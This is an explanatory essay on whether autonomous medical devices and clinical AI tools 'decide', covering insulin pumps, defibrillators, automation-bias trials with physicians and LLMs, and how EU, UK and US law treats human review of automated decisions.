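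Companies already sell adaptive deep brain stimulators, but *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical uptake as still at an early stage. In the largest home trial, which enrolled 68 people, the two-threshold version gave patients an average of about 1.4 more hours a day of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements. But results varied widely. 22 patients did better than on conventional stimulation, and 13 did worse. About a third of those enrolled dropped out of the analysis because they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or their signals were too poor.

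### What varies between the devices

These devices all act without a clinician approving each change, but that leaves a lot of room for differences.

| Device | Time for a person to step in | What the software selects | Disagreement about the aim | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Minutes to hours | Insulin between meals, and corrections | How tightly to control glucose | Fixed |
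| iLet | Minutes to hours | All insulin doses | How tightly to control glucose | Partly learned from the user |
| Defibrillator | Seconds | Wait, pace or shock | When to treat a fast rhythm | Fixed |
| SEDASYS | Seconds to minutes | Less propofol, or none | How deeply to sedate | Fixed |
| Adaptive stimulation | Under a second to minutes | Strength of the current | Which symptoms matter most | Mostly fixed, with personal thresholds |

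Whether a person can approve each decision depends on the time available. A person could in principle approve every adjustment an insulin pump makes, but at one every five minutes, this would require 288 approvals a day, including overnight. Stepping in afterwards is more realistic, though imperfect. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, the iLet's software assumes that insulin peaks in the blood 65 minutes after delivery. Someone who notices an excessive dose after ten minutes can eat some sugar to counter it, but can't remove the insulin.

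People can disagree about what a device should aim for, even when the target is a simple number. Researchers have usually judged insulin systems by time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, but Breakthrough T1D's definition uses 70 to 140 because newer evidence links time in that range more closely to damage in small blood vessels. People also differ in how much risk of low glucose, or how many alarms, they will tolerate. The disagreement goes further in Parkinson's disease. About 45 per cent of patients in the home trial preferred adaptive stimulation, even though they recorded fewer good hours in their diaries than with conventional stimulation. They may have valued steadiness or fewer side effects. If so, a controller that did better on the trial's main measure might still have served those patients badly.

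It can also be hard to say whether a rule is learned. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a pilot study in which six adults used a pump with a small neural network in place of the usual controller. Nobody chose the network's weights, but 99 per cent of its small doses were within about 0.03 units of what the original algorithm would have given. On the functional account, a network that closely copies a rule people chose hardly seems to decide anything, even though it is AI in the usual sense. The same would not be true of a network that found a better rule than its designers had.

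### Whether these devices only do what a thermostat does

A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off, and people don't regard this as thinking. An insulin pump does much the same with glucose and insulin, so the pump may not seem to decide anything either. More complicated arithmetic doesn't obviously change this, because industrial ovens use the same kind of three-part formula as many insulin pumps.

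One reply is that the comparison is sound but doesn't settle anything. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that one can legitimately say even a thermostat has beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. He thought such talk was most useful for machines whose workings people don't fully know. That could explain why an iLet user finds it natural to say that the pump decided on six units, while an engineer at Beta Bionics might talk about the algorithm. But this way of speaking can be useful without establishing who should answer for the dose.

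A more direct reply is to compare the device's treatment with the same treatment given by a person. People would say that a paramedic who reads a heart monitor and gives a shock has made a decision, and so has a parent who works out a child's insulin dose at bedtime. It seems arbitrary to call the same shock or dose a decision when a person gives it and mere regulation when a device does, especially when a mistake could kill someone.

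A healthy pancreas is a counterexample to this reply. It releases insulin all day in amounts that matter just as much, and nobody thinks it is making decisions. Insulin doses became decisions for people with type 1 diabetes because their bodies stopped regulating glucose and a person had to do it. So whether something made a decision depends on how it produced the dose, not on whether the dose is important or a clinician might have chosen it.

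Like the junior doctor with the fluid protocol, the paramedic can take account of things outside the rule. If the monitor shows what looks like ventricular fibrillation but the patient is sitting up and talking, the paramedic checks for a loose electrode. A defibrillator with a damaged lead might misclassify electrical noise as the same rhythm and deliver a shock, because it cannot detect that the patient is talking. Manufacturers can improve the device's rule by adding a check for lead faults, but the device still can't respond to anything its designers left out.

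The thermostat comparison works well for the defibrillator and Control-IQ. It fits the iLet less neatly, because the iLet learns how much insulin its user needs for a usual lunch, and nobody entered that number. But people wrote its learning procedure, and a heating system that learns when a family gets up is still recognisably a thermostat. The comparison would be weakest for a controller that had learned from thousands of patients when to depart from ordinary dosing, and whose makers couldn't explain why it did so.

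### Whether "rarely" holds at home

Algorithms act on patients alone more often in diabetes care than in hospitals. *Closed-loop therapy* cites an analysis of more than 100,000 people with type 1 diabetes who used one pump model, the Medtronic 780G. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* reports that more than 9,000 people kept the closed loop running for a median of 94 per cent of the time. If the 100,000 Medtronic users did so for even 80 per cent of the time, software would be adjusting insulin for about 80,000 of them at any moment, without a clinician approving each change. By comparison, the first phase of Utah's prescribing pilot covers 250 patients.

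Those figures may make the pumps look better than they are. The Control-IQ analysis included only people with enough sensor data, who were probably more committed than average. Boughton and Hovorka cite a study in which a third of people using an older Medtronic pump, the 670G, gave up the automatic mode within a year. Even if half of all pump users did the same, many thousands of people would still be getting insulin automatically.

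A hybrid insulin pump needs the patient's input at mealtimes, but it often delivers treatment with nobody involved at night, when the patient is asleep. The work the software has taken over was mostly the patient's, so a rule that a clinician must stay in the loop would bring in someone who was seldom involved before.

Defibrillators complicate the count in another way, because they monitor the heart continuously but rarely treat it. The 719 people in the study of mistaken shocks had 590 shock episodes, an average of less than one each over the whole trial. Counting shocks therefore makes autonomous action look rare, but a count of people whose treatment would start without anyone's approval would include every patient with a working device.

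The claim that algorithms rarely act alone could be limited to AI, since most of these controllers use rules that people wrote. The narrower claim may well be true for now, although Isaacs reports that insulin systems based on neural networks have reached phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually come before approval. But it would not cover algorithms in general. It would be safer to say that algorithms rarely set their own targets. Even the iLet, which doesn't let anyone change a dose, requires a person to pick a target of 110, 120 or 130.

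## Whether a clinician's approval makes the decision the clinician's

Nobody can approve every dose from an insulin pump or every shock from a defibrillator. But with much other clinical software, nothing happens to the patient until a clinician accepts the output. Defenders of the tool view rely heavily on this step, arguing that a doctor who accepts a recommendation they could have rejected has made the decision.

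The argument that a doctor's approval makes the decision the doctor's is persuasive only if the doctor really could have rejected the AI's recommendation. A hospital doctor with 40 AI-drafted prescriptions to approve before lunch, for example, needs time to think about each patient. The doctor also needs information from outside the software, since a summary that leaves out an allergy will look consistent with a prescription that ignores it. Spotting a mistake takes competence in medicine and in the ways this software tends to fail. The doctor must also be free to say no without being penalized. The commentary that Duke Health describes adds the practical ability to intervene, which the doctor lacks if the pharmacy has already dispensed the drug.

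### What doctors do when the advice is wrong

Researchers can test approval by giving doctors bad advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

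Physicians who got the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so the drop on the cases with errors was presumably about twice as large. It might have been larger still if every participant had consulted ChatGPT, but according to NEJM Clinician only about 70 per cent did.

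This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. But no group in the trial worked without AI, so some of the 14 points may come from the second group not getting help, rather than from doctors giving up right answers. To separate the two, researchers need to know what each doctor thought before seeing the advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians could then change their answers after seeing those from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

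In 48 cases the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these and abandoned it in 17. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they rated none of CORA's citations as supporting its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they rated at least one as supporting it.

So these doctors were checking what appeared on the screen, but partly against sources that CORA had picked, which are a poor substitute for independent information. The numbers in the last comparison are small, though the gap is very wide.

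*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

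Real products are hopefully wrong less often than that, but a lower error rate may not help the reviewer. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs. If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day with software that misreads one in 500, the software will make an error about once every ten working days, and the radiologist has to be alert when it does.

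### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Clinicians also reject many software alerts and much software advice. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. The Dutch psychiatric nurses disregarded a violence score throughout its pilot. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study improved their answers greatly, but they still rejected CORA's correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases in which they had been wrong.

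*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some evidence from ordinary practice. It reports a trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's assessment of the patient and others didn't. The researchers used the doctors' clinical notes to try to tell the two groups apart, and did little better than chance. They take this as compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. It probably is, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had barely read the assessments.

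This evidence counts against the idea that clinicians simply obey, but it doesn't show that they are deciding. A doctor who dismisses a drug warning unread has given it no more thought than one who accepts a recommendation unread. Even dismissals that are usually correct may involve no judgement, because if only one warning in 20 matters, a doctor who dismisses them all will be right 95 per cent of the time.

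Doctors may defer to some automated advice and dismiss other advice for the same reason, which is to save work. A drug warning interrupts a doctor who already has a plan, so ignoring it is easier than reconsidering the plan. A recommended diagnosis often arrives before the doctor has settled on one, so accepting it is easier than working one out.

### Taking part of a recommendation

Clinicians can respond to treatment advice in ways that fall between accepting and rejecting it. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive-care clinicians recommendations from the AI Clinician, the experimental sepsis system, and asked them to think aloud as they worked through real patients' records. The system sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, with five levels of each.

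The clinicians fell into four groups. One group ignored the advice in every case, and another always relied on at least part of it. A third considered each recommendation as a whole and either followed or overrode it. The fourth "negotiated", following some parts of a recommendation and adjusting, rejecting or delaying others. Explanations of the advice made clinicians more confident but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it.

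A clinician who negotiates has made a decision. If the software recommends little fluid and a high dose of vasopressor, the clinician might hold back the fluid, start the vasopressor at half the dose and look again in an hour. But the software estimated the value of the two recommended doses together, and Sivaraman and colleagues say the effect of following only part of a recommendation is undetermined. Their clinicians were also talking through old cases rather than treating patients, so the study is better evidence of what clinicians can do with a recommendation than of what they do during a busy shift.

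### Nurses who objected to an alert

The freedom to disagree depends a lot on rank. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

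Hart had the information and the competence to disagree, and he had looked at the patient, but he lacked the authority. The hospital called AI a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. That was true for the physician, who changed the treatment with one order, but much less true for Hart, who had to defy an instruction. The software raised a flag, and the protocol and the charge nurse turned it into an order for fluids.

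Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate each one. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, said that decisions remained with care teams. Both could be right, because a nurse may be free to conclude that an alert means nothing even though the hospital has already decided that the nurse must evaluate it, including when that means leaving a sicker patient.

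Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health, complained that a chest-worn sensor flagged changes in patients' vital signs without giving specifics. She felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the sensor after a pilot because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. These few accounts can't show how common such pressure is, but a laboratory study of individual doctors would miss it altogether.

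### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

A clinician can be blamed for a recommendation despite having little say in it. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe what they consider the standard design, in which software reads a patient's electronic data and recommends, for example, that she start insulin. The clinician can accept the recommendation or set it aside and decide in the usual way. The clinician considers the patient's circumstances and wishes only at this stage, and may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

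If a patient is harmed, the clinician is the easiest person to pursue. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a component, because the clinician draws liability away from the people who designed, bought and approved the system. They see a parallel in self-driving cars. They write that in many collisions involving Teslas, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, which left the driver formally in charge with no time to act.

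They also worry about how a bad outcome affects the clinician. Doctors involved in an error often feel responsible and sometimes become seriously ill. Working out what went wrong can help them, but if nobody can explain the software's mistake, the only lesson left may be to stop using it.

Being accountable for an outcome doesn't show that the clinician decided it, because a hospital can make someone accountable by adding a signature box. If the doctor with 40 prescriptions has ten minutes for all of them, the hospital will know from the signature whom to ask about a mistake, but the signature is little evidence of who made the choice.

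David Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the tool turns out to be right, the doctor may be liable for a late diagnosis.

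Suppose 100 doctors each face this choice and four of the nodules are cancerous. If they all accept the flag, 96 patients have a biopsy they didn't need, and few will complain. If they all override it, those 96 patients avoid the biopsy, but four get a late diagnosis, with a record showing that the doctor dismissed a warning. The biopsies may be worth it, but a doctor who wants to stay out of trouble will accept the flag without asking whether they are, because doctors are free to override it but more likely to be blamed if they do.

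Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that clinician review "rests on a fragile assumption" that people can both care for patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors. The *Lancet* article summarised by HIFA, a health information network, goes further and calls such oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

The trials support the more modest criticism. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial gave up about a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted and kept the rest. Review is therefore not a failsafe, but it is well worth having as long as it isn't the hospital's only check.

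### Designs that give the reviewer something to judge

Lawton and colleagues would keep the clinician but change the software's output. The software could predict the patient's blood results and her risk of a heart attack under each treatment, rather than recommend insulin, and leave her and the doctor to discuss the predictions. The doctor would then have no recommendation to approve without scrutiny. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that patients should help to interpret the output as well as state their preferences. This is useful in practice because a patient may know something that the record doesn't contain, such as that she was taking a friend's steroid tablets when her blood sugar was high.

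*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on the Shared CAIRE project, in which some of the same researchers tried out six designs. Clinicians held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section, using a prototype that only appeared to be AI. The designs ranged from a tool that just displayed relevant information to one that dealt with the patient before the consultation and whose result the clinician later approved or vetoed. Clinicians and actors were both concerned about what happens when the tool and the clinician disagree, and everyone agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The project team conclude that clinicians need to keep their autonomy, and warn that clinicians may otherwise switch the tools off.

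A less drastic change is to tell the reviewer which outputs to distrust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. The result is encouraging, but a doctor who rejects advice because the light is red is still following software, so the light helps most if it prompts the doctor to reassess the patient.

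Another approach makes the software's work easier to check. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that orders tests and makes diagnoses without writing any text. At each step it gives every option a probability, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For one patient with abdominal pain, it put the chance of a blood clot in the lung at 45 per cent after an abdominal scan and 96 per cent after a chest scan. A reviewer can see both numbers, delete a test result and run the case again to see whether it mattered.

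Decision2Care was right in 86.5 per cent of 546 emergency admissions, and in 98.5 per cent of the half in which it was most confident. It made about four errors in that half and 70 in the other. A hospital could have doctors review only the less confident half. They would have twice as long for each case and would still review nearly all the cases Decision2Care got wrong, but the hospital would have to admit that no clinician was reviewing the rest.

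### When the software is right more often than the reviewer

All these designs assume that the reviewer can recognise a mistake, which may not be true on hard cases. In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that imitates a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, order tests and argue about the results. Park Jeong-min (2026) gives the figures in *Better than a doctor*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time. Generalist doctors were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22 per cent without. On cases from an American emergency department, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors scored 47 per cent.

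The study did not test specialists or whole teams, who would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Still, generalists do review software's output, and it is hard to attribute a gap of 47 points to these limits alone.

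Consider what happens if one of these doctors, with textbooks to hand, reviews the system's diagnoses in 100 such cases. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the cases divide up roughly like this:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 30 | 6 |
| Doctor wrong | 53 | 11 |

A doctor who overrules the system at every disagreement makes 36 correct diagnoses, and one who never overrules it makes 83. Review raises the total above 83 only if the doctor overrules the system more times in the six cases where only the doctor was initially right than in the 53 where only the system was. A doctor who behaved like the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study would keep about four of the six right answers and accept about 34 of the 53 corrections, for a total of about 68. That is far better than the doctor alone but worse than the system with no reviewer.

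The published figures imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5 per cent), compared with 608 for the physicians who had seen it. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers, but in 67 other cases they finished with a wrong answer when CORA's was right.

An earlier trial had suggested the same thing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with the model and 74 per cent for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls this "sobering" for those who hoped that people and AI would do best together.

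These comparisons favour the software in one respect, because somebody has already collected and recorded the facts. At the bedside, the record can be wrong. Bao and colleagues traced each of Decision2Care's four confident errors to a single imaging report, which a doctor who had examined the patient might have doubted.

Accuracy also matters less where there is no single right answer. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of another bleed. Guidelines don't settle which option is better. Pozzi and colleagues reject any general rule that the doctor should defer to the software, overrule it or ask a colleague, because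 both proposals may be partly right. The software's recommendation may reflect how similar patients fared, but the doctor also knows what this patient fears. A short course of treatment, with less risk of bleeding, might suit the patient better than either proposal.

When a diagnosis has a right answer and an AI system is usually right in cases where it and the doctor disagree, the doctor may do best to accept its output. This can be a real decision, made for a good reason, but it is a decision to rely on the system, and it would be the same for every patient. The hospital could have made that decision once, when it bought the software, in which case the doctor's approval of each case adds little beyond a name in the record.

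### How to tell a decision from a formality

The rate at which clinicians agree with the software is the easiest figure for hospitals to collect, but it shows little about how well clinicians review the recommendations. For example, two doctors might each review 100 recommendations, five of which are wrong. If one rejects the five wrong ones and the other approves those but rejects five good ones, both have an agreement rate of 95 per cent. For the same reason, the 91 per cent agreement rate in Utah's prescribing pilot can't establish how good the physicians' review was.

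Chanda and colleagues used two better measures: how often clinicians accept correct advice after getting the answer wrong themselves, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. To measure these, a hospital would have to record the clinician's opinion before showing the software's, at least for a sample of patients, and later find out which opinion was correct. It could also insert known errors into the queue, with someone ready to stop them before they reached a patient.

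A hospital can easily measure how long approvals take. If a doctor approves 40 prescriptions in six minutes, each gets an average of nine seconds, which isn't long enough to open the patient's notes. The hospital can check whether anyone opened them. It can also compare the work involved in approving and rejecting a prescription. Where approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written justification and a call from a manager, doctors approve some prescriptions to avoid the extra work.

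A clinician who catches most of the planted errors, and sometimes changes course after looking at the patient, is making the decisions, as the tool view claims. But a clinician who approves nearly all of the errors within seconds has not decided anything about those patients. That clinician may have decided to trust the software, or the hospital may have made that choice by allowing six minutes for the job.

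## What the law counts as a decision, and who answers for it

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law restricts important decisions about people that no human has meaningfully considered. A signature alone doesn't count as meaningful consideration, so a hospital that gives a doctor six minutes to approve 40 prescriptions may have a legal problem as well as a medical one. The United States has no national rule of this kind, but some states have barred AI from making certain health-care decisions.

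### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review".

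An organisation might try to avoid the rule by saying that it only supplies a number and somebody else decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument in the dispute that led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

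The CJEU rejected this argument. It noted that the GDPR doesn't define "decision", and gave the word a broad meaning that could include the result of a calculation. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a score was too low. Because the lender drew "strongly" on the score, the CJEU held that producing the score was "in itself" a decision.

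The judges also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how the scoring worked. So the court chose its meaning of "decision" partly to ensure that someone had to explain the scoring to the woman. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, said it was less clear that a credit score was a decision, and noted how heavily the court relied on the German court's description of what banks did.

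### Whether a clinical score could be one too

The SCHUFA case was about credit, so applying it to medicine is an inference. Suppose a clinic pays an outside company to score referral letters for urgency, and normally offers no appointment to patients who score below 20. Last year 300 patients scored below 20, and the clinic's doctors gave appointments to three of them anyway. The score then determined the outcome for 99 per cent of those patients, much as SCHUFA's low scores did for borrowers. The company would find it hard to argue that it only supplied information.

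A sepsis alert is less likely to count as a decision, because such alerts are often false and clinicians have good reason to check before they treat. A low score may be closer to SCHUFA's credit score. If the night staff assess only the patients who set off alerts, nobody comes to see the woman with pneumonia because she scored 25. But a court would first have to accept that leaving a patient alone can be a decision. Hospitals also often run such software themselves, in which case there may be no outside company trying to escape the rule.

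If the score were treated as a decision, the hospital could not always rely on consent, because a patient with sepsis may be too confused to give it. Article 22's conditions for using health data include no exception for emergencies, so the hospital would need either a law that authorised the scoring or a clinician who looked at every patient properly. Having a clinician do this would remove much of the reason for having the score.

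Rijo describes a CJEU ruling of February 2025 under which organisations must also explain to the person the procedure and principles they actually applied. They can't refuse by citing trade secrets, but must put that claim to a court or regulator. A list of the model's inputs would presumably not be a sufficient explanation for the woman who scored 25.

Article 22 might still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says the amendments would weaken Article 22, which is currently a prohibition with exceptions. It also reports that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change, and that the proposals were still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026.

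### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from a general ban to permission with safeguards. The safeguards must let people learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

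The ban largely remains for health data, so most clinical software will not benefit from the more permissive approach. A hospital can leave a significant decision to software if the patient explicitly consents to the use of all the personal data involved. Without that consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either required or authorised by law or necessary for a contract with the patient.

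The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explained the new test in draft guidance in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human reviewer should understand the system's limits and risks, take account of the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review has to happen for every person and before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough.

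By this standard, Utah's prescribing pilot would count as solely automated from its second phase, when renewals go to the pharmacy before a physician reviews them. Prescriptions from the doctor with nine seconds for each one would probably count as solely automated too, even though the doctor approves them all in advance.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The hurried doctor has an opportunity to reject each prescription, so the 40 approvals would not count as entirely automated under this test. Parliament evidently distinguished between being able to intervene and actually considering a case, and required actual consideration from ordinary organisations.

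In its draft guidance, the ICO also comes close to taking a side in the dispute between the tool view and the functional view. When a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept and its system then accepts or rejects each one, the ICO says "the decision was made by a human, not the system". But if a lettings platform analyses someone's rental history and behaviour to judge whether they are a risk, the ICO counts the result as the system's decision. Designing or building a system doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

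In medicine, this reasoning would support the tool view for a ventilator that only follows its designers' formulas, and the functional view for a sepsis model that learned its own weights. The Saudi sepsis alert is harder to classify because its designers set the whole rule, as the shop did, but it also uses personal data to assess a patient's risk, as the lettings platform does.

In Britain, a government minister can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular cases. Such regulations could mean that a hospital's software no longer counts in law as making decisions, even if neither the software nor what its doctors do has changed.

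### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes another approach, requiring human oversight of "high-risk" AI, including many medical devices. Under *Article 14*, makers must design these systems so that people can monitor them, interpret their output, override it and stop the system safely. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when it gives recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons".

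That phrase implies that a person will decide, but the article doesn't require a person to approve each medical output. It does require this for some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU's legislators could therefore have required case-by-case approval for a diagnosis, but they did not. Instead, the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system works. This is probably sensible, because an automatic insulin pump would be useless if two people had to confirm every output.

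The duty doesn't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic program in July 2028 and use it for years without the oversight rules applying. The duty may also change before it takes effect. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the Commission has proposed making the EU's medical device rules the main framework for medical AI.

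### State laws that reserve decisions for people

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers when they judge whether care is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. It doesn't regulate how hospitals diagnose or treat patients. Software may help assess medical necessity, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. A licensed physician or another competent health professional has to make that determination after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation.

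The requirement to consider the patient matters because insurers already had doctors who signed refusals, so a law that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

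SB 1120 appears to let insurers approve care by software alone. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its software approves 800, a clinician has to consider only the other 200. The retinal program does the reverse, acting most independently when it finds that a patient needs no further care for a year. The difference makes sense, because a patient can lose her sight after a mistaken all-clear, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money.

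Illinois went further, but only for mental health. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state's licensing department, describes a law that prohibits anyone from using AI for "therapeutic decision-making". Plural Policy's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025) summarises the original bill, which barred licensed therapists from using AI to make "independent therapeutic decisions". The final law kept that ban and also stops therapists from letting AI talk to clients as a therapist would, or draw up treatment plans without their review and approval. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for keeping notes.

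The word "independent" leaves it unclear whether a quick approval counts as a human decision. Suppose software drafts a plan of twelve weekly sessions for a man with panic attacks, and the therapist approves it in five seconds. If the approval counts, the therapist made the decision and the plan is legal; otherwise, the AI decided independently. British regulators have drafted criteria for distinguishing these cases.

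The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". This wording classes the software as a kind of provider, along with the unlicensed human therapist. But the state can fine only the people and companies that offer the software.

### When the FDA treats software as support

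American federal law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The condition most relevant to who makes the decision is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The aim is that the professional doesn't "rely primarily" on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic. If it shows that the patient's kidney function has halved and cites the dosing guideline, a doctor can check both, and the program could fall outside device regulation. If it discloses only that the recommendation came from a model trained on two million patients, the doctor can accept or reject the advice but can't review its basis, and the program would be subject to device regulation.

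The FDA's test depends on what the software allows the doctor to do, while the British test depends on what the reviewer actually does, so the two can give opposite answers. A doctor who never reads the kidney result is relying entirely on the first program, yet the program remains unregulated because it was designed and labelled for someone who would read the result. An AI system that marks scans is still a device even if a radiologist carefully examines every scan it marks, because software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption.

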